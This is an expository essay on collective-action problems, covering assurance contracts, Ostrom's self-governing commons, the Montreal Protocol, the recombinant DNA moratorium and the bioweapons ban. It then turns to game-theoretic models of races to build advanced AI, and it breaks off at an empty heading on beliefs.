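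Costly signals can work in a stag hunt. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a hunter who intends to hunt stag gains 2 points if she persuades the other to do the same (4 instead of 2). One who intends to chase hares gains only 1 (3 instead of 2). Giving away meat worth 1.5 points is therefore convincing, because only the honest hunter would profit from it. In the robbers' dilemma, by contrast, a player who plans to defect gains 4 points by winning the other's trust (5 instead of 1), while one who plans to cooperate gains 2 (3 instead of 1), so the defector would give up more to send the same signal.

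A commitment by only one player doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. If A gives up the option of defecting, B defects and gets a payoff of 5. In a stag hunt, one player's commitment would be enough, since B does best by hunting stag if A is certain to do so.

Players can commit to cooperating by leaving deposits with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. If each player deposits 3 points, T falls from 5 to 2 and P from 1 to −2, so cooperating becomes the dominant strategy. The deposit must be larger if defections are hard to detect. If the third party detects only one in four, the deposit must exceed 8 points to outweigh the 2 points a player gains by betraying a cooperator.

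### Contracts that wait for others

A player can also bind herself on condition that others do the same. Suppose the two robbers can first sign a contract to cooperate, and a third party will enforce it only if both sign. If either refuses, the contract is void and both defect as before.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing never leaves A worse off than refusing, and it carries no risk of the sucker's payoff of 0. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way.

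With more players, the outcome depends on how many signatures the contract requires. In the public goods game with ten players and a tripled pot, a contract that needs all ten signatures gives everyone $30 instead of $10, but a single refusal voids it. A contract that needs only eight signatures still takes effect if two players refuse, but players are again tempted to stay out. A player who expects eight others to sign gets $34 if she refuses and $27 if she signs.

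Even when signing is free, people may not sign. If two people are going to refuse a contract that needs all ten, the other eight gain nothing by signing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed that an entrepreneur pay signers a bonus if the contract fails. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes an example in which ten people each value a project at $100 and it costs $800, or $80 each. If the bonus is $5, a person who expects the others to refuse gets $5 by signing and nothing by refusing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) explains that a person who expects the others to sign also does better by signing, because she pays $80 for something worth $100 to her.

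Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that such bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, the entrepreneur may not know what the project is worth to each person. If one of the ten values it at only $60, he will refuse to pay $80, and the entrepreneur will owe the other nine $45 in bonuses. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such ignorance will usually keep the sums raised small. Conditional contracts also need someone to enforce them. Companies in the same country can usually go to court, but no court can reliably compel rival states to keep their word.

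## Communities that changed their own rules

Some communities have limited their own use of shared fisheries, pastures and groundwater without a government or a private owner, in some cases for centuries. Many scholars who studied these resources used to assume this was impossible. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had succeeded with others that had failed. All of them shared what economists call a common-pool resource. As Ostrom explains in *Reformulating the Commons*, keeping people away from such a resource is costly, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

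### Why Olson and Hardin expected failure

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged political scientists' assumption that people with a common interest would act together to further it. He wrote that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless their group is quite small, or coercion or some other special device makes them contribute. Members have little reason to contribute to a benefit if nobody can exclude them from it.

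The special devices include selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalize only those who don't. For example, workers might shun a colleague who won't join their union. But the philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that shunning someone is unpleasant for whoever does it, while the whole union benefits, so each worker would rather leave it to someone else.

Olson thought small groups do better partly because their members notice who isn't contributing. A group may also have one member with so much at stake that it will pay alone. Suppose a levee costs $100,000 and would save a valley $300,000. If a hundred equal farms share the benefit, each gains $3,000 and none will build it. If one estate owns half the land, it gains $150,000 and will build the levee even if nobody else pays.

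Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a herdsman treats his pasture. He observed that society doesn't stop robbers merely by appealing to their sense of responsibility, and he recommended "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". The phrase doesn't specify who agrees to the coercion or who carries it out. Ten years later he was more definite, arguing that the only alternatives to ruin were private enterprise and socialism, and that people would have to obey a force outside themselves, a "Leviathan".

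Many governments took control of forests, pastures and fisheries on similar reasoning, and this sometimes backfired. After Nepal nationalized its village forests to protect them, villagers who felt they had lost control began stripping the forests. In 1978 the government started handing them back.

### What an outside enforcer has to know

Ostrom uses a simple game to show how a well-meaning authority can make things worse. Two herders share a meadow. Each makes a profit of 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he makes 11 and the other loses 1. The authority fines overgrazers 2 but may make mistakes. In the last row of the table, it fines only 70 percent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 percent of those who kept to the limit.

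| | Limit, other limits | Overgraze, other limits | Limit, other overgrazes | Overgraze, other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fines** | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| **Accurate fines** | 10 | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| **70% accurate fines** | 9.4 | 9.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 |

Accurate fines make restraint the dominant strategy. With the inaccurate fines, both herders overgraze and lose 1.4 each, so they would be better off with no authority. A fine of 2 prevents overgrazing only if the authority is right more than 75 percent of the time.

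The herders could instead agree on their own limits and hire someone to enforce them. Each herder benefits as long as their share of the enforcement cost is less than 10. They also know the meadow better than a distant official does, and they see each other's animals every day. Ostrom presents this as one solution among several, since herders can misjudge a meadow too.

### The meadows of Törbel

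The anthropologist Robert Netting traced the history of Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, through documents going back to 1224. The villagers own their fields and gardens privately but share the mountain meadows where their cows graze in summer. In 1483 the village founded an association to regulate the meadows, forests and wasteland. Only citizens could use this shared land, and an outsider who bought property in the village gained no right to it.

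Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines anyone who does and keeps half the money. Cheating is hard to hide, because the villagers count the cows at the start of the summer to work out each family's share of the cheese. The cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss the rules. They also maintain the paths and barns, and those who send more cows usually have to do more of the work.

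For timber, a forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Teams from the eligible households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then decides who gets each stack, so nobody gains by making one larger than the rest.

The meadows have stayed productive for centuries. The villagers had lived with private property for just as long, so they didn't keep the meadows in common out of ignorance. They used common ownership for land with low and unreliable yields per acre. Beyond Törbel, Haller and colleagues describe Swiss organizations that have also managed shared pastures and forests for several centuries.

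### The nets of Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, also made ingenious rules. They catch anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long. There is room for only two nets at a time, and some places and hours are much better than others, so the fishers rotate the nets in a fixed order. Paul Alexander spent two years in the village and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, even though there were three murders and seventeen other serious assaults during his stay.

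The turns were fair, but the number of nets kept growing. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited it jointly, each got 1/320. If one of them instead took a share in a 21st net, each got 1/168. A new net thus benefited the family, even when it added nothing to the total catch.

A 1933 law limited the village to the 32 nets it already had, but officials didn't enforce it. Then a new road and an ice factory opened up the market for fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. After repeated petitions from the fishers, the government agent agreed in 1946 to hold the number at 77, and for almost two decades it grew only slowly. In the 1960s, however, two faction leaders used their political connections to get 24 more nets approved. The other fishers tried to keep these out by restarting the rotation at net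 1 whenever the newcomers' turn approached. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

By 1971 Mawelle had about a hundred nets, though 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water seven times a year. The fishers understood the problem, and a half-mile net is too big to hide. But the newcomers faced no penalty for breaking the limit, because the police protected them.

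### Eight principles

The communities that had lasted used very different rules, but Ostrom found that all of them shared seven features and that the larger ones shared an eighth.

| Principle | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Keeps outsiders from taking what members save | Buying land in Törbel gave no right to the meadows |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | Makes limits workable and matches duties to benefits | Farmers in Alicante, Spain, whose dam stores water, buy it at auction; nearby farmers without storage take turns |
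| 3. Users who can change the rules | Lets people who know the resource correct mistakes | Törbel's cattle owners meet every year |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Shows members whether others are complying | Spanish irrigators can dismiss their guards |
| 5. Penalties that start small and increase | Corrects a lapse without making an enemy | Japanese villages began with cash or sake and could end with banishment |
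| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Decides what counts as breaking a rule | Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral |
| 7. A government that lets users organize | Stops rule-breakers from going over the group's head | Mawelle lacked this |
| 8. Small groups nested inside larger ones | Deals with each problem at its own scale | Spanish irrigators organize by small canal first, then by larger ones |

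The fourth principle partly answers Elster's question of why anyone would bother. Monitoring may take almost no effort. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next in line is already waiting and notices at once if the previous one runs over. Monitoring also benefits the person who does it. Ostrom thinks that most users keep the rules on the condition "I will if you will", so they need to know what the others are doing.

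These communities were more forgiving than a grim trigger strategy, which ends cooperation after one defection. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their fine was a donation to the village school. In another village, during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone was taking wood illegally and knew the others were too. Witnesses kept quiet because they expected the hardship to pass, and the commons survived.

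### How far the evidence goes

Ostrom checked 14 cases against the principles. The six she judged robust had every principle that applied to them, while none of the five failures had more than three. She had derived the principles from most of the robust cases, so those cases support the principles less than they seem to. The failures are a fairer test, and so are three groundwater basins near Los Angeles. The basins met two of the principles while their users were competing to pump the most water, and all eight after the users reformed the rules. Ostrom wasn't willing to call the principles necessary.

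She had also chosen the oldest communities because they had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it works. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used laboratory experiments to test the common assumption that people can't make credible commitments in the face of strong temptation unless an outsider enforces them. They compared talk alone, sanctions alone and the two together, and concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "Self-Governance Is Possible".

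Another objection is that villagers with a long shared history have unusual advantages. Ostrom grants that in the oldest cases people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, cared about their reputations, and weren't deeply divided by wealth or ethnicity. In repeated-game terms, they had high discount factors.

The farmers of Gal Oya, a large irrigation project in Sri Lanka, had few of these advantages. They were settlers from different regions, with mostly Sinhalese farmers upstream and Tamil farmers downstream, and farmers on one channel spoke of past murders over water. A Sri Lankan research institute and Cornell University sent young graduates to live among them. The graduates first helped the dozen or so farmers on a single small channel solve one problem, such as a broken gate, and only later helped them form larger councils. In January 1983 a visitor saw 15 Tamil and 12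 Sinhalese farmers chopping tree roots out of a channel whose far end had been dry for about twenty years. Their work brought water to another 1,000 acres. But outsiders had started the process, and Ostrom still classed the new institutions as fragile.

### Who does the work of making rules?

A good rule benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to create it. The political scientist Robert Bates therefore argued that creating rules is itself a collective-action problem, just as hard as the one the rules are meant to solve. The water users around Los Angeles show how a group can overcome this problem.

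California law gave users good reason to pump as much as they could, since continuous use helped establish a right to the water. In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 users combined. It came close to being the member in Olson's theory who pays for a shared benefit alone. From 1914 to 1923 it paid to spread floodwater over gravel beds so that the water would sink into the basin, where anyone could pump it out. By the 1930s the city was no longer willing to subsidize the others. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed, and in 1937 took them to court.

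The lawsuit meant that if the users couldn't agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before they would have gone on pumping. Nobody could be sure of winning. They also agreed on the facts, after an investigation costing about $53,000 found that they were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could sustain only 21,900 (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping in equal proportion, by about a quarter. The court appointed an official to monitor them.

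The neighboring West Basin had about 500 users. None was dominant, but 19 of them took 85 percent of the water. The users could borrow Raymond's formula, and they began with a study, which was cheaper than a lawsuit. Nine coastal cities helped commission it, and it found that seawater threatened the whole basin, not just the wells along the shore. The main users then formed an association, with dues roughly in proportion to the water each one pumped. Expensive steps, such as litigation and a new water district, came later. Each step brought some benefit of its own, so nobody had to risk much on the final result.

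In the Mojave Desert, a water agency tried to settle the water rights for a region with 15 basins in a single lawsuit. The users had no association where they could discuss the problem, and they didn't agree on which areas were short of water. The lawsuit stopped in 1974, and by 1990 nobody had limited the pumping.

California helped the successful users by providing the courts, much of the technical knowledge and part of the money. Ostrom doubts that they could have succeeded under an indifferent government.

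### Conditions to check

Ostrom lists six conditions that make a group more likely to adopt better rules, roughly in order of importance. They can be put as questions about any group:

1. Do most members believe that they will be harmed if the rules stay as they are?
2. Would the new rules affect most of them in similar ways?
3. Do they care enough about the future to give something up now?
4. Can they get information, change the rules and enforce them at a fairly low cost?
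5. Do most of them trust one another and return favors?
6. Is the group fairly small and stable?

Group size mattered least, although Olson had given it great weight. The largest Spanish irrigation system in Ostrom's study had about 13,500 farmers and lasted for centuries, while the Mawelle fishery failed with just over 200 net fishers.

Mawelle and California suggest two further questions:

7. Can the group keep newcomers out, or bind them to the same rules?
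8. Will the authorities above the group support its rules, or at least not protect those who break them?

Each of Ostrom's cases lay within a single country, where a court or a ministry could uphold the users' rules or wreck them.

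## States and scientists that held back dangerous technology

No court can make a government keep a treaty it wants to break. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Barrett (1994) studied treaties that hold without a court because each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. He found that such treaties can often achieve little. Yet one of them, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, has nearly eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1974, biologists halted some of their own experiments without any treaty. The ban on biological weapons that governments agreed to in 1972 was much less successful.

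### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The gases destroy stratospheric ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light, so using them in one country leads to more skin cancer worldwide. A country that gave up CFCs would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with the rest of the world. It might not reduce total emissions much, because production could move to countries that still allowed it, an effect economists call leakage.

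As Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the negotiators responded by banning trade between members and nonmembers in these chemicals and in products containing them. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 countries, and giving up CFCs takes 10 from a country's welfare but adds 1 to the welfare of every country, itself included. Without a trade ban, each country loses 9 by giving up CFCs, whatever the others do, although each would gain 90 if all of them did.

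Now suppose that a trade ban costs a country 0.2 for every country on the other side of it. If z of the other 99 countries have joined, a country loses 0.2(99 − z) in trade by joining and 0.2z by staying out. Its gain from joining is therefore

−9 − 0.2(99 − z) + 0.2z = 0.4z − 28.8,

which is positive when z is more than 72.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining without a trade ban | Gain from joining with a trade ban |
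|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −28.8 |
| 50 | −9 | −8.8 |
| 72 | −9 | 0 |
| 99 | −9 | 10.8 |

The trade ban hurts the first countries to join, because it cuts them off from almost everyone else. But once 73 others have joined, a country loses more by staying out than by joining. This turns the free-rider problem into something like a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which nobody joins and another in which everybody does. *Earth stewardship* credits Barrett with the idea of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and gives Montreal's trade threat as an example of successful coordination.

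The Protocol also had a minimum-participation clause. It would take effect in January 1989 only if at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The clause works like the conditional contracts described earlier. If neither the cuts nor the trade ban in the example applied until 74 countries had ratified, a country would risk nothing by ratifying early, and would be better off as a member once the treaty took effect.

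The members never had to impose the trade ban they threatened. Such a threat works only if others believe it, and Barrett thinks this one was credible because the ban would also have protected members from leakage.

According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol and was planning to make and use more CFCs. Poorer countries started with easier limits but had to reach the same end point as rich ones. In 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would pay poorer ones' costs through a Multilateral Fund. *What Is the Montreal Protocol?* reports that the fund has supported more than 8,600 projects worth over $3.9 billion. In the example, a country whose cost falls from 10 to 4 gains by joining once more than 57 others have joined, rather than 72.

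Substitutes also lowered the cost of giving up CFCs. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty that ended their CFC sales also gave them a new market.

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* now lists 198 parties, and the Secretariat reported in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

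Scientists compare the emissions that members of the Montreal Protocol report with measurements of the atmosphere, which can reveal cheating. At their November 2026 meeting, the members discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the Protocol now also covers. They asked for more analysis but couldn't agree on new monitoring stations. The World Meteorological Organization warns that the existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

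A participation clause and a penalty don't guarantee success. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, also took effect only after enough countries had ratified it, but Barrett thinks the clause did little to change their behavior. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next limit, so an offender could insist on a generous one or break that limit too. Under Montreal's trade ban, by contrast, the other members would have imposed the penalty.

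### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that harmless microbes might acquire genes that made them resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. On July 26, 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

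The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Both it and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) say that all researchers observed the moratorium, although many objected to it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this claim can only mean that no violation came to light.

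A laboratory that ignored the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments might have got ahead of its rivals. Money was already at stake, since Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on the technique that year, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes. But academic scientists mostly gain from an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to the colleagues who judge their papers and grant applications. A company that could profit from an unpublished result wouldn't face the same check. Complying also required little, since the moratorium left other experiments free to continue and a conference was due to review it.

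The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from February 24 to 27, 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The participants agreed by a show of hands that most of the research could go ahead with adequate containment. Containment meant keeping microbes inside the laboratory and using strains that couldn't survive outside it. The organizers attached an outline of how institutions might monitor compliance. The National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976.

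Guidelines suited the scientists better than a longer halt. Berg writes that they wanted the science to move forward and didn't want to leave the rules to others. Governing themselves could also spare them a patchwork of federal laws, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. The water users of the Raymond Basin had settled under similar pressure, knowing that a judge would decide for them if they didn't.

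Berg doubts that the same approach would succeed in later controversies, where economic interests and moral disagreements are stronger. A more critical anniversary essay, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that this kind of scientific self-regulation may protect researchers' autonomy for a while but has ended up creating distrust.

Critics also complained that the conference ignored biological warfare. Berg answers that the misuses they had in mind were still far in the future. But the Soviet Union was already expanding a secret program to apply molecular genetics to weapons.

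### A weapons ban without inspectors

In November 1969, the United States announced the end of its biological weapons program without waiting for a treaty. Britain had already proposed an international ban. American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

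The convention did little to change countries' incentives. A country that cheated might gain a weapon its rivals had given up, and it faced neither inspectors nor anything like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. Scientists at 40 to 50 facilities worked on making microbes deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how many of them worked under civilian cover. Seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed near.

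In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force, the director of one of the main facilities defected to Britain and described the program. If cheating can stay hidden for that long, even a patient government may gain from it. With the robbers' payoffs, a player who values next year's points at 95 percent of this year's will gain by defecting if she expects nobody to find out for 14 years.

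Discovery didn't end the program either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it, without success. When an officer from the program brought its written denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to abolish it. But talks about access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

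Without inspections, a country that complied couldn't easily prove it. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that the US program was continuing. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggests that such reports led Soviet officials to make more anthrax. But after interviewing former officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. Even so, the treaty gave the United States no agreed way to correct the false impression.

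The convention now has 190 members. In 2025, their efforts to strengthen it ended in procedural deadlock, as SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | 24 countries at first, now 198 parties | Researchers in one new field | 190 countries, but mainly two superpowers at the start |
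| **Private gain from defecting** | Cheap chemicals and export sales, which the trade ban reduced | Being first to publish or patent | A weapon that rivals had given up |
| **Visibility of violations** | Fairly high, because the gases can be measured in the air | High for published work, low for secret work | Low |
| **Substitutes** | New chemicals, often from the same companies | The same experiments later, with precautions | Nuclear and conventional weapons |

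The ozone treaty has the most members and the best record, while the weapons ban failed because of a single powerful member, so the number of actors doesn't explain the results. How visible violations are fits the results better, but the Soviet program continued after it was exposed, so someone also has to be able to make violators worse off. Three famous cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

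### Does restraint have to be cheap?

A skeptic could say that people give up a dangerous technology only when they lose little by doing so. Barrett himself calls the conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favourable", because the harm was large and the substitutes cost little. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, some influential countries also had good reason to act even if they acted alone, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the biologists had to wait only seven months, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones.

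But how hard restraint is depends partly on what people do. The Montreal Protocol created a market for CFC substitutes and paid for poorer countries to adopt them, and its trade ban made it expensive to keep using CFCs. Barrett remarks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

Having little to lose also didn't guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, even though giving them up would probably have done little damage to its security. They couldn't reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and Soviet nuclear missiles could. The skeptic is right on the narrower point that none of these cases shows a country giving up, for long, a technology that it thought would decide its security or prosperity.

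Other people cite the same cases as proof that no technology is inevitable. The cases do refute the trap thesis as a universal claim. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a free-rider problem and solved it by changing the payoffs. The United States also gave up biological weapons first, and Soviet intelligence never found any sign that the Americans had resumed their program, even though the Soviet Union itself was cheating.

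However, these cases don't refute the belief Martin found in the AI industry that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. Governments phased out CFCs only after industry had come to depend on them, gene splicing is now routine, and the Soviet Union built its weapons. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting a proposed AI treaty says such precedents show only that governments have done similar things before, not that the treaty would be normal or easy.

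### How well the precedents fit AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls without sacrificing scientific progress. It notes that decades of recombinant DNA work have caused no documented harm to public health. But Berg reports that the overwhelming opinion today is that the experiments posed no risk. If so, the safety record can't show that the controls worked, and similar controls might fail with a technology that is dangerous.

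*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and payments that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares AI with both weapons and environmental problems. AI may cause human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons may, and limiting it may mean giving up economic gains, as environmental rules can.

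That combination makes restraint harder for AI than in any of the three cases. A nuclear power could give up biological weapons without slowing its economy, and a country that gave up CFCs could still run refrigerators. A country that limited its most capable AI might lose both military strength and economic growth and have no comparable substitute.

Finke also found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties in his survey, including the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The biologists in 1974 had at least planned a conference to decide when their moratorium should end. A limit on AI may need a similar plan, because countries that expect large benefits from AI will want to know what would allow them to resume.

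An AI agreement would also leave much less time to detect violations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between two leading AI powers can hold only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The Soviet program stayed hidden for years without giving the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. If a secret AI project could produce such an advantage within months, inspectors would have to find the project before then. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, can take another year to work out where the missing HFC-23 comes from.

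## What kind of game AI developers are playing

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban turned a free-rider problem into something like a stag hunt. If AI developers are already in a stag hunt, they still need good evidence that the others will slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence wouldn't help. Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races to find out which game the developers are in, but their results differ, mostly because of a few assumptions about disasters, prizes and how rivals respond.

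### How careful racers will be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model, assumes that n teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. These payoffs represent everything the teams care about.

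Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all the teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

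or when s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the winner, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Knowing more about capabilities makes matters worse. If everyone's capability is public and e is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. Above that level, the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of building a working AI. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

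| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

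In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't decline to race, and they choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Later models relax both assumptions.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less weight on limiting risks. The first to build AGI gets A, and the other gets B. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

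If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If a country's rival accelerates, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, because it bears c either way. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating then raises the country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 24.

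| Shared cost c | T: accelerate alone | R: both baseline | P: both accelerate | S: baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 60 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 44 | 60 | 20 | −4 | Stag hunt |

In this example, the report's model yields a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 24, despite the report's title. When c is higher, a country does best to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is more than 24/c. This threshold is 60 percent when c is 40 and 24 percent when c is 100, so the countries need less trust when the catastrophe would be worse.

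Even the prisoner's dilemma in the first row does not have to lead to a race if the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose they follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each holds back until the other accelerates and then races from then on. Suppose also that the pace doesn't affect what they earn before AGI arrives. A country that accelerates gets 74 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and otherwise expects 50 because both race. Holding back is worth 60, which is better if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 42 percent.

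An essay from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result with simpler payoffs. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs the same amount. With probability q the winner loses control, and then both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0. Building it alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

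q > W/(W + D).

The game is a stag hunt when q is above this threshold. The threshold is 10 percent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash also argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligent AI amounts to firing it, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. The essay points out that the formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so this fear can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

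But it does affect how much trust the stag hunt requires. If q is 20 percent and D is nine times W, a side should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 44 percent. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 71 percent. Ash's fear is therefore a sound reason to demand better evidence about the other side, but not to give up on an agreement. The essay itself concludes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

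### Beliefs that decide the game

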